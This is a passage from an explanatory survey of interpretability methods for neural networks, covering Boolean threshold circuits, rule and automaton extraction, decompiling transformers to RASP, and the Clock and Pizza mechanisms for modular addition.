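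The loss from converting the blended network into a circuit shrinks as each node's weights concentrate on one gate, and it disappears if they concentrate completely. Otherwise, the circuit needs to be tested separately, because high accuracy in the blended network doesn't show that the circuit is also accurate.

### Threshold units with a required margin

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) avoid the final conversion by requiring each unit to output exactly −1 (false) or 1 (true). Each unit is a threshold unit, which takes m inputs x with weights w and outputs the sign of the weighted sum w · x. One input is always −1, so its weight acts as an adjustable threshold. The squares of the weights must add up to m.

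They add one more condition, which makes the network readable. On every training example, the weighted sum must be at least a set distance from zero:

|w · x| ≥ √(m/σ)

The designer sets σ, usually to 3. Elser and Lal prove that a unit satisfying this condition can depend on at most σ of its inputs, provided it has received every combination of values of the inputs that affect its output.

To prove this, suppose the output depends on n inputs, and the smallest of their weights has size s. Flipping the input with that weight must change the output for some setting of the others. In that setting, the rest of the weighted sum is smaller than s in size, so the whole sum is within s of zero for one of the input's two values. The required distance from zero, √(m/σ), therefore can't be more than s. The squares of n weights of size at least s add up to at least ns², and the squares total m, so s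 is at most √(m/n). Therefore √(m/σ) ≤ √(m/n), which means that n ≤ σ.

With σ = 3, a unit can depend on one input or three. It can't depend on exactly two, because the input with the larger weight would determine the output alone, and inputs with weights of equal size could cancel to zero. A unit with one relevant input copies or negates it. A unit with three must give them weights of equal size, so it takes a majority vote, possibly with some votes reversed. If one of the three is the constant −1, the output is 1 only when the other two are both 1, which is AND. Changing the constant to 1 gives OR.

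The weights are still real numbers, but each unit is a logic gate that a person can name. With 33 inputs, the weights of a three-input gate should be close to ±3.3 or 0, and the large weight of a copying unit should be close to ±5.7.

Elser and Lal found weights near these values in the first layer of their trained networks and a wider range in the later layers. They explain that units deep in a network may always have matching outputs, so a gate can split a weight between two such units without changing its own output. The proof also requires a gate to receive every combination of its inputs, which can't happen when two of them always match. Anyone reading the network has to detect these matches before concluding that a unit really uses four inputs.

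### Training without gradient descent

The condition is awkward for gradient descent, so Elser and Lal use a method from image reconstruction. The solver gives each training example its own copy of the network, with its own weights, and lets the value one unit sends differ from the value the next unit receives.

It then works with two sets of conditions. Set A requires every unit in every copy to obey its threshold rule with the required margin. Set B requires the copies to agree, so that the weights are the same for every example and the values sent and received match. Either set is easy to satisfy alone. If z is the list of all the numbers in all the copies, P_A(z) is the nearest list that satisfies A, and P_B(z) is the nearest that satisfies B. Each step is

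z → z + β · (P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z))

where β sets the step size. When the expression in the outer brackets is zero, the solver has found values that satisfy both sets. Elser and Lal call the size of that expression the gap.

All values are continuous during the search, but once the gap is zero, every unit outputs exactly −1 or 1, so no rounding is needed. Rumelhart and colleagues' network for eight patterns used the value 0.5 in some of its codes. With the same layout, this method finds codes that use only −1 and 1.

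The drawback is that some data can't satisfy the conditions at all. When Elser and Lal replaced those eight simple patterns with eight random ones, the gap never closed, even with a smaller margin, until they added another layer. They also tried to reproduce 1,024 images of the handwritten digit 4 from 16 learned templates. The gap levelled off above 0.4, and the best available compromise matched 81.0% of the pixels, compared with 82.6% for a standard clustering method.

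### Recovering a hidden circuit

Elser and Lal's main test was to recover random circuits from examples. Each circuit had 32 input bits, 32 output bits and five layers of 32 nodes. Each node either copied a value from the layer below or applied a gate, with equal probability. One circuit used AND and OR gates, and the other used three-way majority votes. Elser and Lal negated each connection with probability one half. The learner was given a fully connected network with the right number of layers and nodes, and had to find the wiring and the gates.

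With 128 examples, the trained network got many bits wrong on new inputs. With 256 or more, its accuracy approached 100% for both circuits. This doesn't prove exact recovery, because the solver stopped after a million steps and Elser and Lal describe the accuracy as on track to reach 100%. They also measure accuracy per bit, so a network with 99% accuracy and independent errors would get all 32 bits right only 72% of the time.

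A rough calculation explains why the change comes where it does. Each unit can copy one of 33 values or vote on three of them, with any choice of negations:

2 · 33 + 8 · 5,456 = 43,714 options

For 160 units, this gives about 2^2466 circuits. Many of these differ only in the order or negation of their hidden units, which leaves about 2^1868 distinct circuits. Identifying one takes 1,868 bits. Elser and Lal estimated that each example supplies 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit, since the output bits are partly predictable from each other. Dividing 1,868 by these figures gives 176 and 132 examples, and the observed change occurs between 128 and 256. The general bound for a class of this size requires about 130,000 examples to guarantee an error rate below 1%, because it must allow for wrong circuits that give the right output on almost every input.

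Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent did much worse. On the majority circuit with 256 examples, they fitted the training data perfectly but on new inputs got only 74.3% of the bits right and the whole output right less than 0.25% of the time.

To check whether the ordinary networks failed because their values weren't binary, Elser and Lal trained four variants by gradient descent. These are the percentages of bits the variants got right on new inputs:

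| Variant | 256 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units output −1 or 1 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| Weights in each layer all have the same size | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| Both | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Smooth threshold function | 72.7 | 78.6 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but none of the variants came close, so binary values and equal weights don't explain the result by themselves. These networks lacked the restriction to one or three inputs per unit.

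### Whether the form or the data did the work

Recovery depended on both the imposed form and the number of examples. The network failed when it had the same form but only 128 examples, and an ordinary network failed with the same 256 examples.

The form also contained much information about the answer. Elser and Lal used the circuit's true width, depth and gate size, and they say that good generalisation depends heavily on this choice. Someone facing an unknown circuit would have to guess all three. If the guess is too small, the gap may stay open, which would at least show that the guess was wrong. A form with too much freedom is harder to notice, because the network can satisfy every condition with the wrong circuit, as it does when there are too few examples.

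An experiment by Elser and Lal shows that the search method also matters. They trained networks to predict one step of Rule 30 on a ring of 16 cells. Rule 30 sets each cell to x XOR (y OR z), where x is the cell's left neighbour, y is the cell itself and z is its right neighbour. They used two versions of gradient descent that favour units with few inputs. One penalised networks for having many sizeable weights, and the other kept only the three largest weights of each unit after every update.

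| Examples | With penalty: correct bits on new inputs | With deletion: correct bits on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.0% | 52.1% |
| 96 | 98.8% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 99.0% | 55.7% |
| 160 | 100% | 55.3% |

The second method imposed almost the same sparse form as the margin does, but it couldn't fit the training data and got at most 66% of the bits right there. With the penalty, the network first fitted the data using many weights, then slowly dropped them until it rather abruptly found the rule. Elser and Lal's own method needed about 96 examples.

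The penalty helped only on this easier task. Gradient descent still did not recover the random circuits with it. On two steps of Rule 30, where each output depends on five cells, the network had difficulty fitting its training data.

Learning Rule 30 also requires less generalisation than Gray's experiment with Rule 150. Among 96 random rows, each cell has each of its eight possible neighbourhoods about 12 times, so every entry in the truth table is represented. The network has to discover which three of the 16 inputs affect each output.

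### When a list of gates is an explanation

Elser and Lal read the learned Rule 30 circuits by ignoring small weights and following the large ones back from an output. Output 6 depended on inputs 5, 6 and 7 and computed

(x AND NOT (y OR z)) OR (NOT x AND (y OR z))

which is XOR written out in simpler gates. Output 15 had a different circuit:

MAJ(NOT MAJ(x, y, z), NOT x AND y, x OR z)

where MAJ is the majority vote. The two expressions agree on all eight rows. So one network had learned the same rule in two ways for different cells, and a reader comparing them gate by gate might think they were different rules.

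The circuits are still useful because they reduce the number of checks needed. Once a reader knows which three inputs an output depends on, eight checks are enough to determine its behaviour. All 16 outputs therefore take 128 checks, rather than one for each of the 65,536 possible rows. This works only if the ignored weights, even combined, are too small to change an output, which a reader can check with a simple sum.

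Multiplication shows what a short list of gates can and can't explain. Elser and Lal trained a network on the complete table for two-bit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 3 × 3. It found a circuit with eight AND gates and one OR gate, plus three units that only copied values. An exact search then found that eight gates are enough and seven are not. For the numbers a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the search returned this circuit (the names are added here):

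```
ones    = a0 AND b0
high    = a1 AND b1
cross1  = a1 AND b0
cross2  = a0 AND b1
either  = cross1 OR cross2
eights  = ones AND high
twos    = either AND NOT eights
fours   = high AND NOT ones
```

For 3 × 3, every input is 1, so "ones" and "eights" are 1 and the other two outputs are 0, giving 1001, or 9. Because "eights" is 1 exactly when both cross products are 1, the line for "twos" is the XOR of the cross products, as in long multiplication. Using "eights" both as an output and to calculate "twos" saves a gate but makes the circuit slightly harder to follow.

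When Elser and Lal raised σ to 5, the network had nine units instead of twelve, but three of the nine were five-way majority votes. Whether this makes the network simpler depends on how easily the reader can follow a five-way vote.

Neither circuit describes how to multiply longer numbers. Elser and Lal trained another network on the three-bit table, which needed three hidden layers of 12 units. They say there is no reason to expect such circuits to extend to other lengths. A gate list has a fixed number of inputs, so unlike ∂ILP's program for multiples of 3, it can't express a rule about numbers of any length.

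The number of gates is a poor guide to whether a person can understand a circuit. The standard way to add two binary numbers uses five two-input gates per column and passes the carry to the next column. An adder for 1,000-bit numbers therefore has about 5,000 gates, but a person only needs to understand five of them and how the columns connect. A random circuit with 160 nodes is much smaller but has no repeated part, so its list of gates may be the shortest explanation of it.

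A trained circuit with thousands of gates may or may not contain a repeated part. If it does, training may have built that part differently each time, as it did for outputs 6 and 15. Sharing one set of weights across all positions would prevent this, and Elser and Lal note that their method could easily do so. But the designer would have to know in advance that the rule repeats.

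## Extracting a program from an ordinary trained network

The networks in the previous section are readable because their designers restricted them before training. Most networks have no such restriction, but researchers can still try to derive a program from the trained weights, a process called extraction. The program explains the network only if the two behave alike, so every method needs a way to compare them.

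### Inserting rules and taking them out again

In the early 1990s, extraction was often the last step of a process that also began with rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's system, KBANN, turned an expert's roughly correct rules into a network, trained the network on examples to correct the errors, and then turned it back into rules.

For example, the rule "if A and B, then C" can become a unit that computes AND. Training then adjusts the unit's weights and may let other inputs influence its output.

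For the last step, Towell and Shavlik looked for groups of similar weights. Suppose a trained unit has weights of 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 0.2 and a threshold of 7. Any two of the first three inputs reach the threshold, but one of them plus the fourth does not, so the unit computes "at least 2 of the first 3". Towell and Shavlik called this an M-of-N rule, and it replaces three AND rules. The rule is exact here, but treating similar weights as equal can change the output of other units.

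KBANN's units start out with names, which makes the trained network easier to read. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, doesn't need named units, because it uses only the network's outputs. It builds a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in an answer. Each branch covers fewer training examples than the one above it, so TREPAN generates more inputs for each branch and labels them with the network's answers. This works for almost any network that sorts inputs into categories, but the tree needn't resemble the network's internal steps.

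### What match accuracy measures

Extracted programs are usually scored by match accuracy, or fidelity, which is the share of tested inputs on which the program gives the same output as the network. It doesn't measure whether those outputs are correct. If a network is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a program matches it on 95%, the program could be right on anything from 90% to 100%. If the program is right on 100%, every disagreement is a mistake by the network, and someone who read only the program wouldn't learn about those mistakes.

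Match accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a network correctly reports whether a 10-bit string contains at least one 1. The program "always answer yes" matches it on 1,023 of the 1,024 strings, or 99.9%, although it ignores its input. Finally, match accuracy compares only outputs. Networks A and B compute XOR by different steps but match on every two-bit input.

### Automata from recurrent networks

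A recurrent network updates a list of internal numbers after each symbol it reads, so it is natural to describe it as a finite-state machine, or automaton. Early methods divided the space of internal numbers into cells and treated each cell as one state. Splitting the range of each number in half gives 256 cells for eight numbers but 2¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. These methods also fixed the cells before extraction began and could not correct a division that was too coarse.

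Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, refine the division during extraction. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string should be accepted. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton is wrong.

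Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to compare. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rougher automaton from the network's internal states, starting with all of them in a single group. They then search this automaton and the one L* proposes in parallel for a string on which the two must disagree, and run the network on that string to see which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* revises its proposal. If the rough automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its groups in two and searches again.

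Suppose a network should accept strings with an odd number of 1s, but no string in its training or test set had more than two 1s. The network has learned to accept strings with exactly one 1, so it gets a perfect test score. After a few membership queries, L* proposes the usual two-state automaton for parity.

Whether the search finds the mistake depends on how the network's states are grouped. If the state after reading 11 has its own group, the search continues to 111. The proposed automaton accepts that string and the network rejects it, so L* adds a third state. But if the state after 11 shares a group with the starting state, the search treats 11 as a return to the start and stops. The method then returns the parity automaton, although the network doesn't compute parity.

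Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the two automata can agree without either being equivalent to the network. Any counterexample the method finds is reliable, though, because it comes from running the network. The method also adds no needless states, since every state in the final automaton reflects a real difference in how the network treats some strings. For some networks, extraction would take a long time and produce an automaton with over 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limit the time or size and keep the last automaton proposed.

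They applied the method to networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test strings from simple languages. Some of the networks had not learned the intended language, and the method easily found strings outside both sets that they misclassified. These examples don't show how often the networks make errors. The result applies to the original networks because the method never changes their weights.

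### RASP and length generalisation

A transformer processes many positions in parallel and has no single state that it updates after each symbol, so an automaton is a less natural description of it. The same three researchers proposed a different language, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer. This RASP-style program reverses a string:

```
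opposite = length - 1 - indices
match    = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reversed = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For the string "cat", the indices are 0, 1, 2 and their opposites are 2, 1, 0. The "select" line pairs each position with the position at its opposite index, and the "aggregate" line copies the letter from there, which gives "tac". The program works for strings of any length. Together, these two lines correspond to an attention head, while arithmetic at a single position corresponds to a feedforward layer.

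A RASP program also shows how many layers and attention heads are enough for a task, and RASP's inventors found that this helped predict how many a trained transformer needs. Such a prediction doesn't show that the transformer runs the program. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), attention in the trained transformers resembled the RASP programs to varying degrees, and only partially for reversal.

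Zhou and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), they found that transformers generalised to longer inputs when counting, sorting, finding the most common token and copying a list without repeats. Transformers failed to do so on addition, parity and copying a list with repeats, for which nobody knew a RASP-L program.

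Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve training, and report the first strong length generalisation on parity and addition by transformers trained from scratch. In one of their examples, the conjecture correctly predicts a transformer's behaviour where the lowest-degree rule of Abbe and colleagues fails to.

Even so, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program doesn't make a task easy to learn. A large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until training strengthens a useful one. The conjecture is also about tasks, not the computations inside a trained network, so a transformer that handles longer inputs might be running the short program or doing something else that happens to work.

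### Rewriting a transformer exactly

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from the trained weights of such transformers. They first rewrite the whole transformer as a very long program, then delete as many lines as they can, and finally replace what remains with simple named operations.

The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer's vectors are sums. The vector at position i starts as E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ, where E supplies a vector for each token and P supplies one for each position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two vectors through a matrix M of learned weights:

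score = (E·tokenᵢ + P·posᵢ)ᵀ M (E·tokenⱼ + P·posⱼ)

Multiplying this out, as with (a + b)(c + d), gives four scores, for token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The first uses the matrix EᵀME, which has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly the token 14 attends to the token 15. The original weights are much harder to read because they act on coordinates that usually have no individual meaning.

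Layer normalisation, a standard part of a transformer, prevents this separation. Before each layer, it subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole vector, so dividing by it mixes the parts together again. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that multiplying by a fixed constant can replace the division. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly what the transformer does. In practice, they train the constants and accept small changes.

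The length of the resulting program grows exponentially with the number of layers. The program has 56 lines for one transformer with a single layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines for a transformer with four layers of four heads each.

### Pruning and simplifying

Huang and colleagues delete a line by replacing its result with a constant. If the transformer's predictions hardly change, the line isn't needed. This is a causal intervention because it tests the line's contribution by removing it.

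The method attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains all the gates together, which avoids testing millions of lines individually. The training objective penalises open gates and changes in the predictions. The method starts with whole attention heads and feedforward layers and divides only those that survive into finer parts, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line one both shrink to the same three lines, which count how often each character occurs and output the one with the highest share.

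The last step is to try replacing each remaining matrix or function with a simple operation, such as "is equal to" or "is one position earlier", and to keep the replacement if the program still matches the transformer. This works for only 34% of the selections, 30% of the final projections onto output tokens and 19% of the feedforward operations in the published programs. The rest stay as tables of numbers or fitted functions, which a person has to interpret by looking at their inputs and outputs.

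Huang and colleagues leave the original transformer unchanged and compare every program with it. But each program is a simplified version of the transformer with some newly fitted parts, so only its match accuracy shows how well it describes the original.

They count an extraction as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and keep the shortest program that achieves this. On most tasks, a match requires the same prediction at every position that counted in training. This requirement is strict for long outputs. A program that disagreed with the transformer at one position in 1,000, independently each time, would match a complete 100-token output only 90.5% of the time. For tasks with a single output token, such as parity, the same threshold allows the program to differ from the transformer on one answer in ten.

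### A program for copying a list

One of the extracted programs copies a list in which no token occurs twice. In simplified notation, it is:

```
s1     = select(position == current position - 1)
a1     = aggregate(s1, token)
s2     = select(a1 == current token)
a2     = aggregate(s2, token)
output = a2, or the end marker if nothing stands out
```

The first two lines store the preceding token at each position. The next two look for a position whose stored token equals the current token, and fetch the token at that position.

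Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, and the transformer has already copied 14 and 23:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| a1 (previous token) | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |

The current token, 23, has only one match in the bottom row, at position 3, where the token is 6, so the program outputs 6. The program treats the separator as a special case, so the copy begins with the first token. Other researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, in large language models.

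The program also shows why repeated tokens are a problem. In the list 14, 23, 14, 9, the token 14 matches two positions, so the program would fetch a mixture of 23 and 9. For lists that may repeat single tokens but never a pair of neighbouring tokens, one extracted program uses combinations of three tokens instead.

The equals signs stand for matches that are only approximate. Huang and colleagues' version of RASP, like a transformer, turns scores into proportions that sum to 1. Suppose one matching position scores 10 and every other position scores 0. The match then has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other position. With 150 positions it gets over 99% of the total weight, but with 100,000 it gets only 18%. A reader who took the equals sign literally would expect the program to work at any length.

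Another extracted program checks brackets nested at most four deep. It computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the text so far, and allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers

There is always exactly one start marker, so after n tokens its share is 1/n, and the condition is equivalent to requiring a depth below four. The program never computes the depth as a whole number, so depths of three and four differ by only 1/n. This difference shrinks as the text gets longer, much as the effect of one bit on an average does in parity.

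### Results by task

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They also used lengths up to 150 when pruning the programs and measuring match accuracy. They tried many designs for each task and always kept the transformer that generalised best, along with some others for comparison. These are some of the results:

| Task | Accuracy, lengths up to 50 | Accuracy, lengths 101–150 | Program found |
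|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character (1 layer) | 100% | 98.4% | yes |
| Sorting | 97.8% | 100% | yes |
| Copying without repeats, 2 layers | 100% | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying without repeats, 4 layers | 100% | 0% | no |
| Parity | 93.9% | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0% | no |
| Brackets up to 4 deep | 100% | 98.3% | yes |
| Brackets up to 3 deep | 100% | 100% | no |
| Strings without 000 | 100% | 100% | no |

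The two transformers trained to copy lists performed the same on short lists. The smaller one also worked on long lists, and extraction produced the program above. The larger one got every long list wrong, and no program was extracted from it.

The best transformer generalised to longer inputs on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method found a program for all eight. It found none for the other three, which were parity, addition and copying with repeats. Of the 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), the best transformer generalised on 14, but the method found programs for only nine of those. It found none for the three languages on which the transformer failed to generalise.

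The link between generalising and yielding a program also weakened when Huang and colleagues trained ten transformers with different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven yielded a program. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten transformers of one design yielded programs, although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. Overall, 56 of the 80 transformers generalised and 56 yielded a program, but the two groups weren't identical.

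Different transformers trained on the same task sometimes yielded the same program. All ten transformers trained to find the most frequent character yielded the same one, while nine trained to copy their input in reverse yielded four different programs.

### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues argue that the failures are informative because a transformer that doesn't generalise probably relies on shortcuts, so no short program for it exists. This is plausible, but their test for a match also makes it harder to extract programs from such transformers. A program had to match the transformer up to length 150, including every wrong answer on long inputs. Even if a transformer ran a simple program on short inputs, its erratic behaviour on long ones could prevent a match.

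They checked this with six transformers that were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor on longer ones. When they required a program to match the transformer only up to length 50, they could extract one from three of the six. So at least half of these extraction failures came from the transformers' behaviour outside the training range. Extraction still failed for the other three, which suggests that their correct answers come from something more complicated. The three new programs can't explain why the transformers fail on long inputs, because the programs don't match the transformers on those inputs.

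The brackets show that a failure can also come from the extraction method. Changing a 4 to a 3 in the program for four levels adapts it to three, so a short program certainly exists for the task. The transformer for three levels was perfect on long inputs, but extraction failed because a constant couldn't replace the division in layer normalisation, which the transformer may have used in its computation. Huang and colleagues concede that extraction may fail when a short program is present, either for this reason or because a feedforward layer doesn't separate into parts, but they consider this uncommon. On the formal languages, though, extraction failed for five of the 14 transformers that generalised.

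One of the five languages may have no suitable program. Its strings are made of 0s, 1s and 2s and must contain a 0 with only 2s after it. An earlier theoretical result suggests that C-RASP, a dialect whose programs produce only counts and true-or-false values, can't express this rule. The transformer still scored 100% on the long test inputs, but Huang and colleagues note that they didn't choose especially hard inputs.

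Whether an extraction counts as a success also depends on the 90% threshold. For brackets up to 12 deep, match accuracy fell just below 90% after the first round of pruning and later rose above it, so the extraction counted as a success. A failed extraction shows that this search found no short program in this language that matched well enough. It doesn't rule out a program in another language or one that a better search would find.

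### Making the network smaller first

Extraction is easier if the network is as small as possible. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer whose vectors have only two numbers, so they could plot every internal state as a point. Whenever a plus sign appears in a sequence of numbers, the transformer must output the most recent even number. From the plots, they read off a six-step procedure. The plus sign attends most strongly to even numbers, and more strongly to recent ones. Attention then moves the plus sign's point into the region for the right answer.

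This describes the original network, but only one trained example of it. Mahajne and Moldwin support their reading by tracing a sequence through the network. They don't report running the six steps as a separate program, so there is no match accuracy to compare with other methods.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automate the whole process for recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, searches for a very small network that gets all 65,536 test examples right. It then rewrites the network in simpler coordinates, rounds it and turns it into Python.

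Changing the coordinates of a network's internal state can make its weights readable without affecting any output. Suppose a network counts the 1s in a string with a single internal number h. For each digit x, it replaces h with h + 0.37x, and at the end it outputs h/0.37. If we measure h in units of 0.37, the update becomes h + x and the output becomes h, which is recognisably a counter. MIPS uses matrices to make the same kind of change in networks with several internal numbers.

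After this, MIPS rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number. Rounding can change the network's behaviour, especially on long inputs. For example, a network that multiplies a stored value by 0.999 at each step keeps 98% of it after 20 steps but only 37% after 1,000. If the weight is rounded to 1, the value stays the same. The Python program could therefore give correct answers on long lists where the original network fails.

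MIPS next looks for bits or whole numbers among the internal states. In a network that adds two binary numbers column by column, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry. Unlike Primozic's adder, which has no separate value for the carry, this network has to store it between columns. If a network's states instead lay at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, MIPS would read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5, because each state equals 0.2 plus 1.5 times the corresponding whole number.

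Finally, MIPS lists how these bits or numbers change at each step and searches for the shortest formulas that fit. For bits, it tries every way of assigning the clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits and 40,320 for three, but about 21 trillion for four, so this search can't scale much beyond three bits.

MIPS produced a fully correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task on which training didn't reach 100% accuracy, so the 30 failures were failures of extraction. The results therefore don't measure how often recurrent networks learn such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from that time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that it missed.

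The 32 programs describe simplified and rounded versions of networks that MIPS had selected for being small. The criterion for success was that a program solved the task, not that it matched the network. The networks made no errors on the tested inputs, so a program that solved the task also matched its network on those inputs, but the two may differ on others.

### Replacing a language model with a logic circuit

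Huang and colleagues decompiled transformers that had each learned one artificial task. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) converts two language models that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. The models are DistilGPT2, which has six blocks of attention and feedforward layers, and BERT-base, which has 12. Before the conversion, Li and colleagues trained both models further to sort tweets into four emotions.

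Li and colleagues first replace the last block with a logic circuit, then retrain the remaining blocks to work well with it. They repeat this block by block, back to the first. Each internal value in the finished circuit is true or false, except for the small whole numbers it uses to score and count. The last step adds up whole-number votes for each emotion.

They built two versions. In one, each attention head selects the positions whose scores are close to the highest. In the other, learned true-or-false rules make the selection. For comparison, they also trained a simple model that only counts word pieces and ignores their order:

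| | DistilGPT2: correct | DistilGPT2: match | BERT: correct | BERT: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | | 77.8% | |
| Circuit, highest scores | 66.5% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| Circuit, learned rules | 57.4% | 59.7% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Word counts | 64.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 65.0% |

(Match is the share of test tweets on which the model gives the same answer as the original network.)

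The better circuits match the original networks only four to six percentage points more often than word counts do, and the circuits with learned rules match them less often than word counts do. On tweets from other sources, agreement is lower for every method, but the better circuits lead word counts by 13 to 19 points. The better circuits therefore capture something that word counts miss, though their agreement with the networks is far below the 90% that Huang and colleagues require.

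These circuits describe a modified network. Retraining changes the lower blocks before the method converts them, so the circuits for those blocks no longer imitate the original ones. Li and colleagues also used only training tweets that the original network had classified correctly, so they weren't trying to reproduce its mistakes. With one to three blocks converted, the hybrid networks were slightly more accurate than the originals, but their agreement with them had already fallen to between 82% and 93%.

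Li and colleagues trace why the circuit made from DistilGPT2 labels one test tweet "sadness". The tweet's writer says they are so exhausted they could cry, and adds a crying emoji. The largest single contribution adds 127 points to the score for sadness and subtracts 57 from the score for joy. It applies when a certain attention head selects a position in a particular state, and here the head selects the emoji. A rule with five conditions puts the emoji in that state. One condition is met because a head selects "cry", which the circuit groups with word pieces such as "miss" and part of "anxiety".

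This is a chain of logical steps that a person can follow, but 73 such conditions contributed to the result for this tweet, and the complete circuit contains about 240,000 condition terms in its tables and rules. The chain explains how the circuit reached "sadness". DistilGPT2 may have reached its answer differently, and the two give different answers on about three in ten test tweets.

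## Whether a network has one correct reading

Match accuracy compares only outputs, so several groups have looked inside small networks to find out which procedure each network uses. Some have reached different answers for nearly identical networks.

### Adding by rotation

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 8 + 7 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer soon fitted the training pairs but kept failing on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

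The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle (−0.5 and −0.866 for 8, −0.866 and −0.5 for 7) and combines them with two school identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

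The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which each step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. The right answer gets the top score on all five, while a wrong answer that scores high on one usually scores low on another.

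Nanda and colleagues first found this procedure as wave patterns in the weights, then tested it by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the output of each of 433 of the 512 hidden units with a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency, which increased the loss by only 3%. When they removed the ten directions through which the hidden units pass on these sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 (ln 113) that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

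Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network was building this procedure and its output was coming to rely on the five frequencies, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Someone who looked only at outputs during that period would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general. Accuracy jumped only when the memorised answers faded.

### A second way to add

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the transformer can lead it to learn a different procedure. They call the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both represent the numbers as points on circles, but the Pizza starts by averaging the two input points.

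For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.683, −0.683), at 225°. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is at 45°, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the average is on. It can do this with absolute values. If C is the sum of the two cosines and S the sum of the two sines, a simple version computes

(|C| − |S|) / 2 and (|C + S| − |C − S|) / 2√2

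For 8 and 7, both C and S are −1.366, so the results are 0 and 0.966. This point is again at 90°, so the answer is again 3, but the point is slightly closer to the centre than the Clock's (0, 1). It moves closer still as the two numbers get further apart:

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock: score of the right answer | Pizza: score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 9 + 6 = 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
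| 10 + 5 = 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 11 + 5 = 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last pair lies on opposite sides of the clock, so its average is the centre, and the Pizza can't use that point to distinguish between the lines. Using several circles reduces this problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

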